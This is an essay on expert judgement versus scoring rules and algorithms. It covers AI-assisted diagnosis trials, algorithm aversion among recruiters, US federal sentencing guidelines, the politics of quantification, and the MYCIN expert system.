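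Randomised trials with doctors have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a first trial by Goh and others, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

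In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors did each time they disagreed with an AI. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

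The doctors would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. When the doctor's final answer and the AI's differed and one of them was right, the doctor was right 31 times and the AI 67, so the doctors' overrides were right about a third of the time.

Citations made it harder for doctors to reject bad advice. When a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Asking experts to check an AI's evidence will not reliably catch its mistakes if the evidence looks convincing.

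The AI in this study used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. On a larger set of similar questions, the same system reached 93 per cent with GPT-5, which would have left the doctors even fewer mistakes to find. The study is good evidence against overruling a stronger AI when the doctor has the same information. But the doctors answered written questions without examining a patient, so the study does not test cases where a doctor has noticed something the AI has not been told, such as a lump felt during an examination.

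### Keeping a log of overrides

Letting experts overrule a rule improves predictions when they know a fact the rule leaves out, when that fact is strong enough to reverse the prediction, and when they can tell such facts from hunches. An organisation can test whether overruling helps by keeping a log. Experts record their predictions before seeing the rule's score. If they then overrule the rule, they write down the fact that justifies doing so, in terms a colleague could check. Someone adds the outcome once it is known.

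A record of the predictions an expert made before seeing the score shows whether the formula should include the expert's rating, and a record of the expert's overrides shows whether the expert should make the final decision. Both records have to include the cases in which the expert was wrong.

Missing outcomes are a problem here too. When a recruiter rejects someone the rule would have hired, the firm doesn't learn how that person would have performed. It could follow the rule in a random half of such disagreements and compare the results. A court could hardly release people at random when a judge thinks they are dangerous, but it could compare judges at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did.

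A log also needs many entries. If 60 of 100 overrides prove right, the true success rate could plausibly be from 50 to 70 per cent. If one expert is right in 12 of 20 overrides, the range is roughly 40 to 80 per cent. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably say which ones.

Grouping overrides by reason is therefore often more useful than grouping them by person. If "spent the final school year in hospital" appears 40 times in an admissions log, and those applicants do better than their scores predicted, the office can add it to the form as a cue. The office can stop accepting a reason that appears as often, such as "unusually charming essay", if those applicants do no better than predicted. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could also limit the number of exceptions, especially for recruiters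 who make many, but warn that this could demoralise staff and stop some recruiters from using valuable information.

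## What professionals say when offered a rule

Most people who assess candidates don't use a rule, so their organisations have no overrides to log. In 1987 Ann Marie Ryan and Paul Sackett surveyed 163 members of a society of industrial psychologists about how they assessed individuals for jobs. Only 2.5 per cent, about four people, combined the information mechanically. Another 55.7 per cent combined it in their heads, and 41.8 per cent looked at a formula's prediction and then made their own. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) report these figures in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, along with a more encouraging one from 2015, when 43 per cent of 1,197 human resources professionals said they combined test scores and interview ratings in a "standardised" way. It is unclear what they took "standardised" to mean.

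Business forecasters are also reluctant. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom either used no algorithm or gave the algorithm too little weight.

### The reasons recruiters give

Neumann and colleagues ran two new surveys of people who make hiring decisions. The first reached 93 people, nearly all German, mostly through a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based hiring. The second recruited 230 people, mostly American, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The method people used most often was holistic for 87 per cent of the first group and 82 per cent of the second, usually in a team discussion. Those who did not always use a rule chose their reasons from a list and could pick several:

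| Reason for not always using a rule | First survey (86 people) | Second survey (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot or do not want to quantify some information | 35% | 18% |
| No rule is available | 30% | 16% |
| Colleagues or managers would not accept it | 24% | 28% |
| A rule together with my own judgement works best | 21% | 23% |
| I do not believe a rule makes better decisions | 20% | 25% |
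| I have a professional duty to use my own judgement | 16% | 23% |
| I did not know that rules make better decisions | 14% | 20% |
| A rule restricts my autonomy | 9% | 23% |
| A rule lowers my professional status | 3% | 23% |

The first survey sampled members of a group for evidence-based hiring, who probably use rules more than other recruiters do. The second sample is worse. After reading an explanation of holistic judgement and rules, respondents had to say which one the decision-maker in each of three short scenarios had used, or whether there was not enough information to tell. Only 7 per cent got all three right, compared with 43 per cent in the first survey and the roughly 4 per cent expected from guessing. Neumann and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the first survey and on two focus groups with 21 Dutch psychologists.

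In the focus groups, some psychologists objected that a rule is not worth building for a post that an organisation fills once or twice a year. One said that the interview should count for more on some occasions than on others, and that deciding this is the core of a psychologist's work. This is close to step 2 of the defence. Others were unsure what a rule was, even after reading about it, but several who had never used one were open to trying.

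### Grove and Meehl's replies

Grove and Meehl had answered most of these reasons in 1996. They replied to 17 objections, a few of which they found plausible. They thought most of the others were confused, uninformed, or based on a stricter standard for formulas than for clinicians.

One common objection was "we use both methods". But the two methods can conflict. If a formula predicts that Jones will do well at dental school, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. The school could still combine the methods by entering the committee's rating in the formula as another cue. The recruiters who mixed the two methods mostly worked the other way round, looking at scores or cut-offs first and then deciding for themselves.

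Another objection was that statistics describe groups and cannot apply to a unique person. Grove and Meehl responded by imagining a prisoner whom a mad dictator forces to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers. One has a live round in one of its six chambers, and the other has live rounds in five. The prisoner will play only once, but would be foolish to think the choice made no difference.

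That reply also succeeds, but it leaves the harder question of which group to use. Meehl was then 75, and an actuary could estimate his chance of dying within a year from figures for white men of his age. His damaged heart valve would raise the estimate, and his daily five-mile walk would lower it. Each figure is correct for its own group, but ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, many too small for reliable statistics. Grove and Meehl had no exact rule for choosing among them. A doctor who estimates the risk without a formula has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer the doctor's estimate.

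Some clinicians said that their important information was qualitative. Grove and Meehl replied that people can code anything they can write down. For example, a clerk can count how often case notes describe a boy as aggressive. They conceded that coding loses some of the flavour of a case history, but clinicians who had read the full history still did not predict better than formulas. This reply answers recruiters who cannot quantify what they know, but not those who do not want to, and the survey put both groups in one category.

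Grove and Meehl granted that nobody can use a formula they don't have, but said that formulas are cheap to build and run. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. If clinicians feared that a formula from elsewhere would fail in their clinic, somebody could tally its successes and failures over a few hundred cases. That is good advice for a busy clinic, but an organisation that fills one post a year would need a few hundred years to check a formula this way, even though it could start using one with equal weights immediately.

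Grove and Meehl's reply about broken legs is weaker. They argued that clinicians' overrides must usually be wrong, because clinicians do not beat formulas overall. But clinicians and formulas also disagree because clinicians weight ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree about 100 patients. In 20 cases the clinician has noticed a rare and important fact, and is right in 15. In the other 80 the clinician has weighted the usual facts inconsistently, and is right in 30. The clinician is right in only 45 of the 100 cases and does worse than the formula, even though the overrides based on rare facts were usually right. Grove and Meehl recognised this possibility and knew of no study that had tested it.

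Some clinicians objected that formulas treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl replied that a doctor who prescribes penicillin because trials favour it can still be kind to the patient. They added that a doctor who chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the doctor's own comfort. Their reply is convincing if the patient cares only about the result, but a prisoner applying for parole may also want somebody to listen, which a more accurate prediction does not provide.

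Grove and Meehl suspected that many objections came from other motives, such as fear of losing work, pride in one's skill and dislike of computers that compete with people. They thought that poor scientific education was probably the most important cause. Surveys are a weak test of this because people may not know their motives, as with the shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings. They may also be unwilling to admit to a motive, such as feeling that a rule threatens their status. Experiments can do better by changing one feature of a rule and recording whether people still choose it.

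### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for preferring human judgement to an algorithm even after seeing evidence that the algorithm predicts better. In one set of experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Its predictions correlated .53 with the students' success, compared with .16 for the participants' predictions.

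Before the final round, some participants saw how the model's predictions had turned out, some saw how their own had, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or on their own.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, both in this experiment and in the three others that tested this. Across all five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the group that had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

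Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In another task, participants had to rank the 50 American states by number of airline passengers. People with no experience of the task expected the model to get about 30 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people actually got about 2. They overestimated both, and seeing the results lowered their confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves.

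The participants were mostly students and online workers with a few dollars at stake. The experiments are good evidence that people can judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own, but they do not show how often this happens among professionals who have used a rule for years.

### Faith in near-perfect prediction

In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), the psychologist Scott Highhouse attributed managers' reliance on intuition to two beliefs. The first is that near-perfect prediction of job performance is possible. Someone who believes this will see a test with a validity of .5 as a failure and keep looking for something better. The second is that managers develop the intuition they need through experience. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on the article, suggests that both beliefs survive because managers probably assume they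 were right about the people they rejected, and so accumulate a long record of apparent successes.

The airline task partly supports the first belief, because people expected far more predictions to be exactly right than anyone could achieve. But they thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right, so the hope of a perfect human forecast cannot be the whole explanation. Among people who thought the model was more likely than themselves to be perfect, only 63 per cent of those who had not seen its results chose it, and 55 per cent of those who had.

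Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated people as better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The participants were partly right, because a fixed formula does not improve until somebody refits it. But people need feedback to improve, and recruiters get little of it.

### A small amount of control

Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, and truthfully told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it.

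The researchers then repeated the experiment with 816 online workers and varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest change allowed to each prediction | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a prediction that is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. If people had wanted control mainly to correct the model's mistakes, they should have cared much more about how much they could change its predictions. Some may not have thought about the arithmetic, but it seems more likely that they disliked having no say in the prediction.

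Letting people adjust a model can improve accuracy if they would otherwise ignore it. In a third experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who chose to adjust the model within 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 24.5 for those who chose to rely on themselves. Because people chose their own method, the gap may partly reflect differences between the groups.

Neumann and colleagues found a similar preference in their 2021 experiments with students. Participants were more willing to use a rule if they could set its weights themselves than if they had to accept the best available model unchanged. The difference was 0.54 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.81 in the second.

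### Who gets the credit

A recruiter who has a say in a rule may still worry that anyone could apply it. *Threat of Technological Unemployment* (Nolan, Carter and Dalal, 2016) found that people thought hiring managers had less control over a decision when the managers used a structured interview, with the same questions for everyone, or used a formula to combine the information.

In a second study, Nolan and colleagues asked practitioners how others would see them if they used such methods. The practitioners expected less credit, and those who expected this were more worried about their value to their employer and less willing to use the method. According to NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by IO Technology* (2016), a blog post about the research, the choice of method explained 22 per cent of the variance in how much control practitioners thought others would see them as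 having. The link between worry and willingness is less certain, because someone who disliked a method for another reason might also have called it a threat. The study also measured only intentions to use a method, so it doesn't show whether practitioners acted on them.

More autonomy may not remove professionals' fear of being worth less to an employer. In *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022), 269 online workers with hiring experience predicted the job performance of 40 applicants. Some had to use a fixed formula, while others could adjust its predictions or choose their own weights. Those with more freedom expected others to see them as more in control, by 0.96 standard deviations, and more competent, by 0.77. But their fear hardly differed, by 0.14, which could be chance.

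The freedom also made their predictions less accurate. The fixed formula had a validity of .36, compared with .31 for people who chose their own weights, .28 for people who adjusted the formula's predictions and .16 for purely holistic judgement. An employer whose staff would otherwise ignore the formula might reasonably accept this loss of accuracy.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made estimates, such as how popular a song would become, before receiving the advice.

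Logg and colleagues' experiments are compatible with those on algorithm aversion. Their participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and they could move their estimate towards its advice without handing over the decision. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Preferences also depend on the subject, and Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's.

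Professionals who regularly made forecasts in their work relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But professionals can also trust an algorithm too much. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, some of the doctors gave up correct answers on an AI's advice.

Surveys of recruiters' own habits may also understate how often algorithms now assess applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers widely use AI to assess applicants' recorded interview answers. A company can buy such a system without persuading each recruiter that it is better.

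### How much of the resistance evidence could change

In the first of the two 2022 surveys, 20 per cent of those who did not always use a rule doubted that rules make better decisions, 14 per cent had not known that they do, and 21 per cent thought a mixture was best. People could give several reasons, so between 21 and 55 per cent gave at least one of these reasons about accuracy. Evidence could change some of their minds. Neumann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short educational video led people to use a rule more and predict more accurately. In *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, an overview of research on hiring and admissions, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) also conclude that training increases the use of algorithms.

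The experiment with small adjustments suggests that some of the remaining resistance might be about control. Among the online workers, 53 per cent refused the model when they could not adjust its predictions, but only 32 per cent refused it when they could change them by 2 percentiles. That concession could hardly affect accuracy, yet it removed two-fifths of the refusals. The proportion among professionals could be quite different, but evidence from a meta-analysis will not necessarily persuade a recruiter who wants a say in the decision to give it up.

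Evidence that a rule is accurate would do even less to reassure a recruiter who fears getting less credit. Nolan and colleagues' first study suggests that this fear is realistic. Proof that a rule predicts better could increase the fear, because the employer would have less need of the recruiter's judgement.

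## Status, accountability and what a score leaves out

Whole professions share the recruiter's fear of losing credit to a formula. In 1970 the sociologists Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille, who had studied a reform of French teaching hospitals, divided professional work into *technicality* and *indetermination*. Technicality is what people can write down as procedures and teach, while indetermination is what they attribute to the practitioner's own talent and experience. They argued that professions differ from other occupations in their high ratio of indetermination to technicality.

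A profession needs both procedure and talent. If medicine were all procedure, hospitals could train cheaper staff to follow it. But medical schools would have nothing to teach if medicine depended on talent alone, and doctors would struggle to show that they knew more than faith healers.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott added competition to this account in a 1988 book. *The system of professions*, a review of the book, explains that he saw professions as competing for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a particular kind of problem. Once a task becomes routine, a profession can lose it to assistants, competitors or machines. Doctors used to take blood pressure themselves, then left it to nurses, and many patients now do it at home, but doctors still decide whom to treat. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's view that abstract knowledge is what allows a profession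 to redefine its tasks, "defend them from interlopers, and seize new problems".

Some professionals now propose a similar division of labour with AI. In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) leave information and analysis to generative AI and reserve expertise and judgement for people. Their example is a student who uses AI to recommend a vaccination strategy that would fail because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust. They list these facts in one sentence, though, so the student could have given them to the AI. Somebody has to know the local conditions, but the example gives no reason to think this knowledge is tacit.

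Professionals gain from calling their knowledge tacit, whether or not it is, so their word is weaker evidence that it is. Suppose nine professions in ten would say that no formula could do their work if this were true, and eight in ten would say so if it were false. Hearing a profession say it should then hardly change anyone's mind. Companies that sell tests and software have the opposite incentive, so their word should be treated with the same caution. The professionals' claim can still be true. Chess masters cannot list the patterns they recognise, even though their ratings would be the same if they could.

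### Actuaries before Parliament

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that professions adopt strict quantitative methods mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. On his university web page, he ties the use of calculation as a basis for social decisions to "a political culture marked by distrust of elites". On this view, a profession that relies on personal judgement may do so simply because it is strong enough to refuse to explain itself.

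One of his cases is Victorian life insurance. A company could collect premiums for years before it paid many claims, so an unsound company could look healthy until it failed. In 1853 a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell which companies were sound. According to *Book review* (2024), a blog post on Porter's book, experienced actuaries from reputable companies answered that no fixed procedure could do it, because soundness depended on "judgment and discretion". About ten years earlier, the actuary Charles Ansell had told another committee that he feared the post of government actuary would go to some mathematically gifted but inexperienced young man straight from university.

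Ansell's fear sounds like a concern about status, but the actuaries also had an argument about accuracy. They warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". If each company makes its own assumptions about how long customers will live, some will be too optimistic and fail. If the state imposes one set of assumptions that is too optimistic, all the companies may fail together. That argument is sound whoever benefits from it, but it does not show that the actuaries' judgement was good. They successfully resisted pressure to make their criteria explicit, so outsiders could not check that judgement.

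The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position. It planned dams and reservoirs, and had to justify each project by showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. *In Numbers We Trust*, another review of Porter's book, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how battles within the federal bureaucracy led to ever more elaborate methods for calculating benefits and costs. Officials could still argue over what to count as a benefit, so the figures remained negotiable. Porter's thesis explains why the engineers had to calculate and the actuaries did not, but not whether calculation made the decisions better. He is sceptical that it generally does.

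### A grid of 258 boxes

Before 1987, an American federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, with virtually no review by a higher court. Marvin Frankel, himself a federal judge, called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" in 1973. He then helped organise an experiment in which 50 judges received identical case files. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports that the sentences for one defendant ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

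Congress responded in 1984 by creating the United States Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge first calculates an offence level by taking a base score for the crime and adjusting it for facts such as the use of a gun. The judge then puts the defendant in a category based on past convictions. In a grid of 258 boxes, the judge finds the box for that level and category, which gives a sentencing range such as 30 to 37 months. The top of the range is at most about a quarter above the bottom.

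Until 2005 the guidelines were binding. A judge could leave the range only for a factor the Commission had not adequately considered, or at the prosecutor's request if the defendant had helped prosecute others. Either side could appeal a departure, but nobody could appeal a refusal to depart, so judges had a good reason to stay within the range.

The sentencing grid is a scoring rule, but it does not predict anything. Nothing that happens after a trial can show that 30 months was the right sentence, although reoffending may show whether the sentence achieved one of its purposes. Judges could therefore object to the grid without claiming to be better at prediction.

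J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, resigned over the federal sentencing guidelines in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Judge to Quit; Cites Sentencing Guidelines* (1990) quotes him as saying that they had turned sentencing into a "numbers game" and that he could no longer be lenient when a case called for it. He also said the job "just isn't as much fun as it used to be". That week he had sentenced a wealthy financier to 46 months for money laundering. He said he might have gone below the guideline range of 41 to 51 months because of the man's many contributions to the community. A critic could object that few poor defendants have a record of philanthropy.

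### Whether judges became more alike

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so large differences between the average sentences of judges in the same courthouse must come mostly from the judges. Anderson and colleagues used this to estimate that the expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17 per cent (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11 per cent (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer. The real improvement may have been smaller, because their estimate did not count parole, which had evened out the time prisoners served under the old system and which Congress abolished in the 1984 law. But Kate Stith, one of the three, was a leading critic of the sentencing guidelines and had no motive to find that they worked.

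In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more freedom. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that differences between judges then doubled. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received a sentence 2.6 months longer than an average judge would have given. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

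The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared 413 judges in 30 cities by how far their sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range. The average spread between judges in the same city rose from 18.2 percentage points in the first period after *Booker* to 27.6 points from 2011 to 2017, though it narrowed in a few cities.

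Greater consistency is worth having only if the sentences are about right. If every judge in a court imposed eight years for an offence that deserved two, the court would have no disparity, but every sentence would be further from the right one than if its judges imposed anything from one year to four. After the Commission's report, one commentator told Law360 that the disparity had mostly come from judges trying to be more lenient than "overly severe" guidelines. Anyone who agrees that the guidelines were too severe could welcome the change and still regret that a defendant's sentence depends more on which judge gets the case.

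Few judges wanted to abolish the grid. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 per cent of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 per cent preferred the old binding ones. The judges were willing to use a score if they could make the final decision, like the participants who accepted a model once they could adjust it slightly. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* notes that Congress never replaced the advisory system.

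### Whose values a score contains

Sentencing has several purposes, such as deterring crime, reforming offenders, keeping dangerous people in prison and giving people what they deserve. A judge who wants to reform offenders may think a defendant's education matters a great deal, while one who cares only about what the defendant deserves may ignore it. Anyone who designs a sentencing grid has to take a position on this.

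The Commission said that its grid was empirical and started from what judges had done in more than 10,000 past cases, which would make it something like a model of the average judge. *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, Wright's review of a book by Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes, says that this description let the Commission avoid choosing openly between purposes of sentencing. But the Commission did choose to lengthen sentences for most violent and drug crimes, make sentences for white-collar crime more severe, and ignore characteristics such as age and military service that had influenced judges. Judges gave probation in almost half of cases before the guidelines and in fewer than 15 per cent afterwards, partly because Congress had also toughened the drug laws.

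Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, use the term *commensuration* for comparing different things on a common scale, and treat it as a form of power. Wendy Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* gives the example of the Orme Dam, which a federal agency planned for more than 40 years to build in Arizona. The dam, which was never built, would have flooded most of the small reservation where a Yavapai community had lived since 1903. Some planners wanted to put all the dam's effects on a common scale so that they could compare it with the alternatives. Many Yavapai objected that their land had no price, so a scale that treated losing it as one cost among others misdescribed what they would lose.

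A defender of scoring can reply that the agency had to decide somehow, and that any decision would give the reservation some importance relative to water supply and flood control. Officials who refuse to score still make that trade-off, but nobody else can see how. When the weights are public, opponents can dispute them, as Denver's police could have disputed the equal weights for bullets. A rule can also contain a veto. The agency could have excluded every site that would flood a community's land without the community's consent, and scored only the rest.

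This is a good reply to people who object to rules in general, but it does not excuse the Commission, which made value judgements and presented them largely as a description of what judges already did.

### When people learn the score

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens when people have a stake in a number. The psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. Both laws apply to scoring rules, because a rule's weights are usually set before anyone tries to raise the score.

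The earlier rule, which gives equal weight to three cues, has a validity of .55. Suppose its weakest cue is hours of volunteering, and once the office publishes the rule, applicants pad their hours until the cue is unrelated to the outcome or the other cues. The rule's validity drops to .47, but if the office notices and removes the cue, the other two give .56. If applicants learned to fake the strongest cue instead, validity would fall to .37, and removing that cue would raise it only to .43.

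*Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses Espeland and Sauder's work on such *reactivity* in university rankings. For example, American law schools spent scholarship money on attracting applicants with high test scores, because those scores raised a school's rank. Lawyers adapted to the sentencing grid too. Each fact changed the range by a known amount, so prosecutors and defence lawyers who had struck a deal had a strong incentive to mislead the judge about what had happened. Wright reports that this became known as "fact bargaining".

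People also adapt to human judges. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) found that prosecutors seemed to choose when to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence according to which judge had the case. University applicants hire essay coaches to impress admissions readers. An office that uses a rule can at least check each cue against outcomes and find out which ones no longer predict them, but a reader who admires a coached essay will probably never know it was coached.

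One advantage of holistic judgement is that it is hard to game, because nobody has written down the weights. But this also means that the people being judged cannot see them.

### A hearing and a reason

Many people think that a defendant or an applicant is owed a decision on their own case, with reasons, even if a formula would decide as well or better. The Cato Institute's *Misguided Guidelines* argues that just sentencing requires an experienced judge to assess each case individually and make a moral judgement. Stith and Cabranes wrote that when a calculation replaces human judgement, "we cease to judge at all", because only a person can apply moral principles to a particular set of facts. Frankel had already objected that individualised justice was on its face in conflict with equality and consistency, which he thought were at least as fundamental.

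A scoring rule can satisfy much of the demand for an individual decision. A judge can still listen to the defendant and decide which facts are true before looking up the sentencing range, and can then explain exactly how the offence and the record led to it. An expert who relies on tacit knowledge cannot give such an explanation, so a profession that promises people reasons can't consistently claim that nobody can state them. Any reasons the expert does give may also be wrong, as the magistrates' rankings of their cues were.

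But explaining how the points add up does not justify the points. Wright describes the Commission's explanations for its rules as somewhere between "terse and nonexistent". Judges who did not know why the Commission had set a particular level could hardly tell whether it had considered unusual defendants like the one before them.

Advisory guidelines are one compromise. The judge calculates the range, hears the defendant, and can go outside the range if the case seems to require it. Porter thinks professional discretion can temper rules in this way (interview, Florin and Porter, *The Greatest Number*). Some defendants get a sentence that fits them better, but the gap between judges is also larger, as Yang measured, so others get extra months because they drew a harsh judge.

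### Weights that nobody wrote down

Letting judges consider the whole person also lets them treat people differently because of their race. *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* reports the Commission's finding that, other things being equal, Black men's sentences were 15.2 per cent longer than white men's just after *Booker* and 19.5 per cent longer after the 2007 decisions. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that Black defendants received two months more than comparable white defendants after *Booker*, about 4 per cent of the average sentence. Baron-Evans and Stith dispute the Commission's analysis, partly because it left out relevant variables, and argue that discretion has made sentencing racially fairer.

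They have a point, because rules can be unfair too. For more than 20 years, federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine when setting minimum sentences, and most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. A court could apply that ratio consistently in every case and still produce a large racial gap in sentences. But everyone could read the ratio in the law. Critics attacked it for years, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1.

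Critics of holistic college admissions had no such number to attack. In the early 1920s Harvard selected students largely by exam, and more than a fifth of its new students were Jewish. Its president, A. Lawrence Lowell, proposed a quota, which the faculty refused to adopt openly. As the sociologist Jerome Karabel recounts in *The Chosen* (2005), Harvard then limited the size of its entering class and gave more weight to "character", which staff judged from references, photographs and personal impressions. The share of Jewish students fell sharply, although no published rule penalized applicants for being Jewish.

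Today's admissions officers have different aims, and many use holistic review to give credit to applicants who had few opportunities. But they still set weights without stating them. When the group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, one dispute was over its "personal rating", a score staff gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. The two sides' economists disagreed about whether this reflected bias, and the trial judge found no intentional discrimination. The economists could test the ratings for bias only because Harvard had recorded its staff's impressions as numbers.

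## Learning from what experts do instead of what they say

A record of past judgements, like Harvard's personal ratings, lets outsiders test the judges for bias. It can also be used to train a machine to make similar judgements. Step 3 of the defence, that a scoring rule contains only stated factors with fixed weights, is true by definition. Professionals who conclude that no machine could do their work make a stronger assumption, that a machine can use only what somebody has stated. That assumption was nearly true when engineers first tried to build programs that reasoned like experts.

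### MYCIN and its rules

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It was one of the first *expert systems*, programs that apply rules obtained mainly by interviewing specialists. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains why MYCIN's knowledge was written as if-then rules. Each rule listed facts that, if true of a patient, were evidence for some conclusion, and gave the strength of that evidence as a number. To decide whether a particular organism was causing the infection, MYCIN looked up the rules that could support that conclusion and asked the doctor for the facts they required.

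Unlike a scoring rule, MYCIN's if-then rules could make one finding count only when another was present, so the program could make configural judgements. But somebody still had to state every fact and combination that mattered.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain. MYCIN worked from the same written summaries as five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the faculty specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

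The best faculty member reached 62.5 per cent, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The test is good evidence that MYCIN could perform about as well as specialists, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

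Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that laboratories eventually identified. MYCIN's would have worked in all ten cases. One case was tuberculous meningitis, which five of the ten prescribers failed to treat. A week of headaches before admission can be a subtle clue to this disease. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN did well partly because it checked for such clues systematically and never left out a rare disease. Some of its advantage, then, came from consistently applying what specialists already knew and could state.

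### Why interviews became the bottleneck

*Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, reports that simple rules could support expert performance, but that a large set of them was difficult to write and maintain. It recommends the method for narrow problems that have a limited vocabulary and that experts need time to reason through. That excludes much of what people call tacit knowledge. A chess master who understands a position in five seconds, or a chick sexer who needs half a second, has no chain of reasoning for an interviewer to write down.

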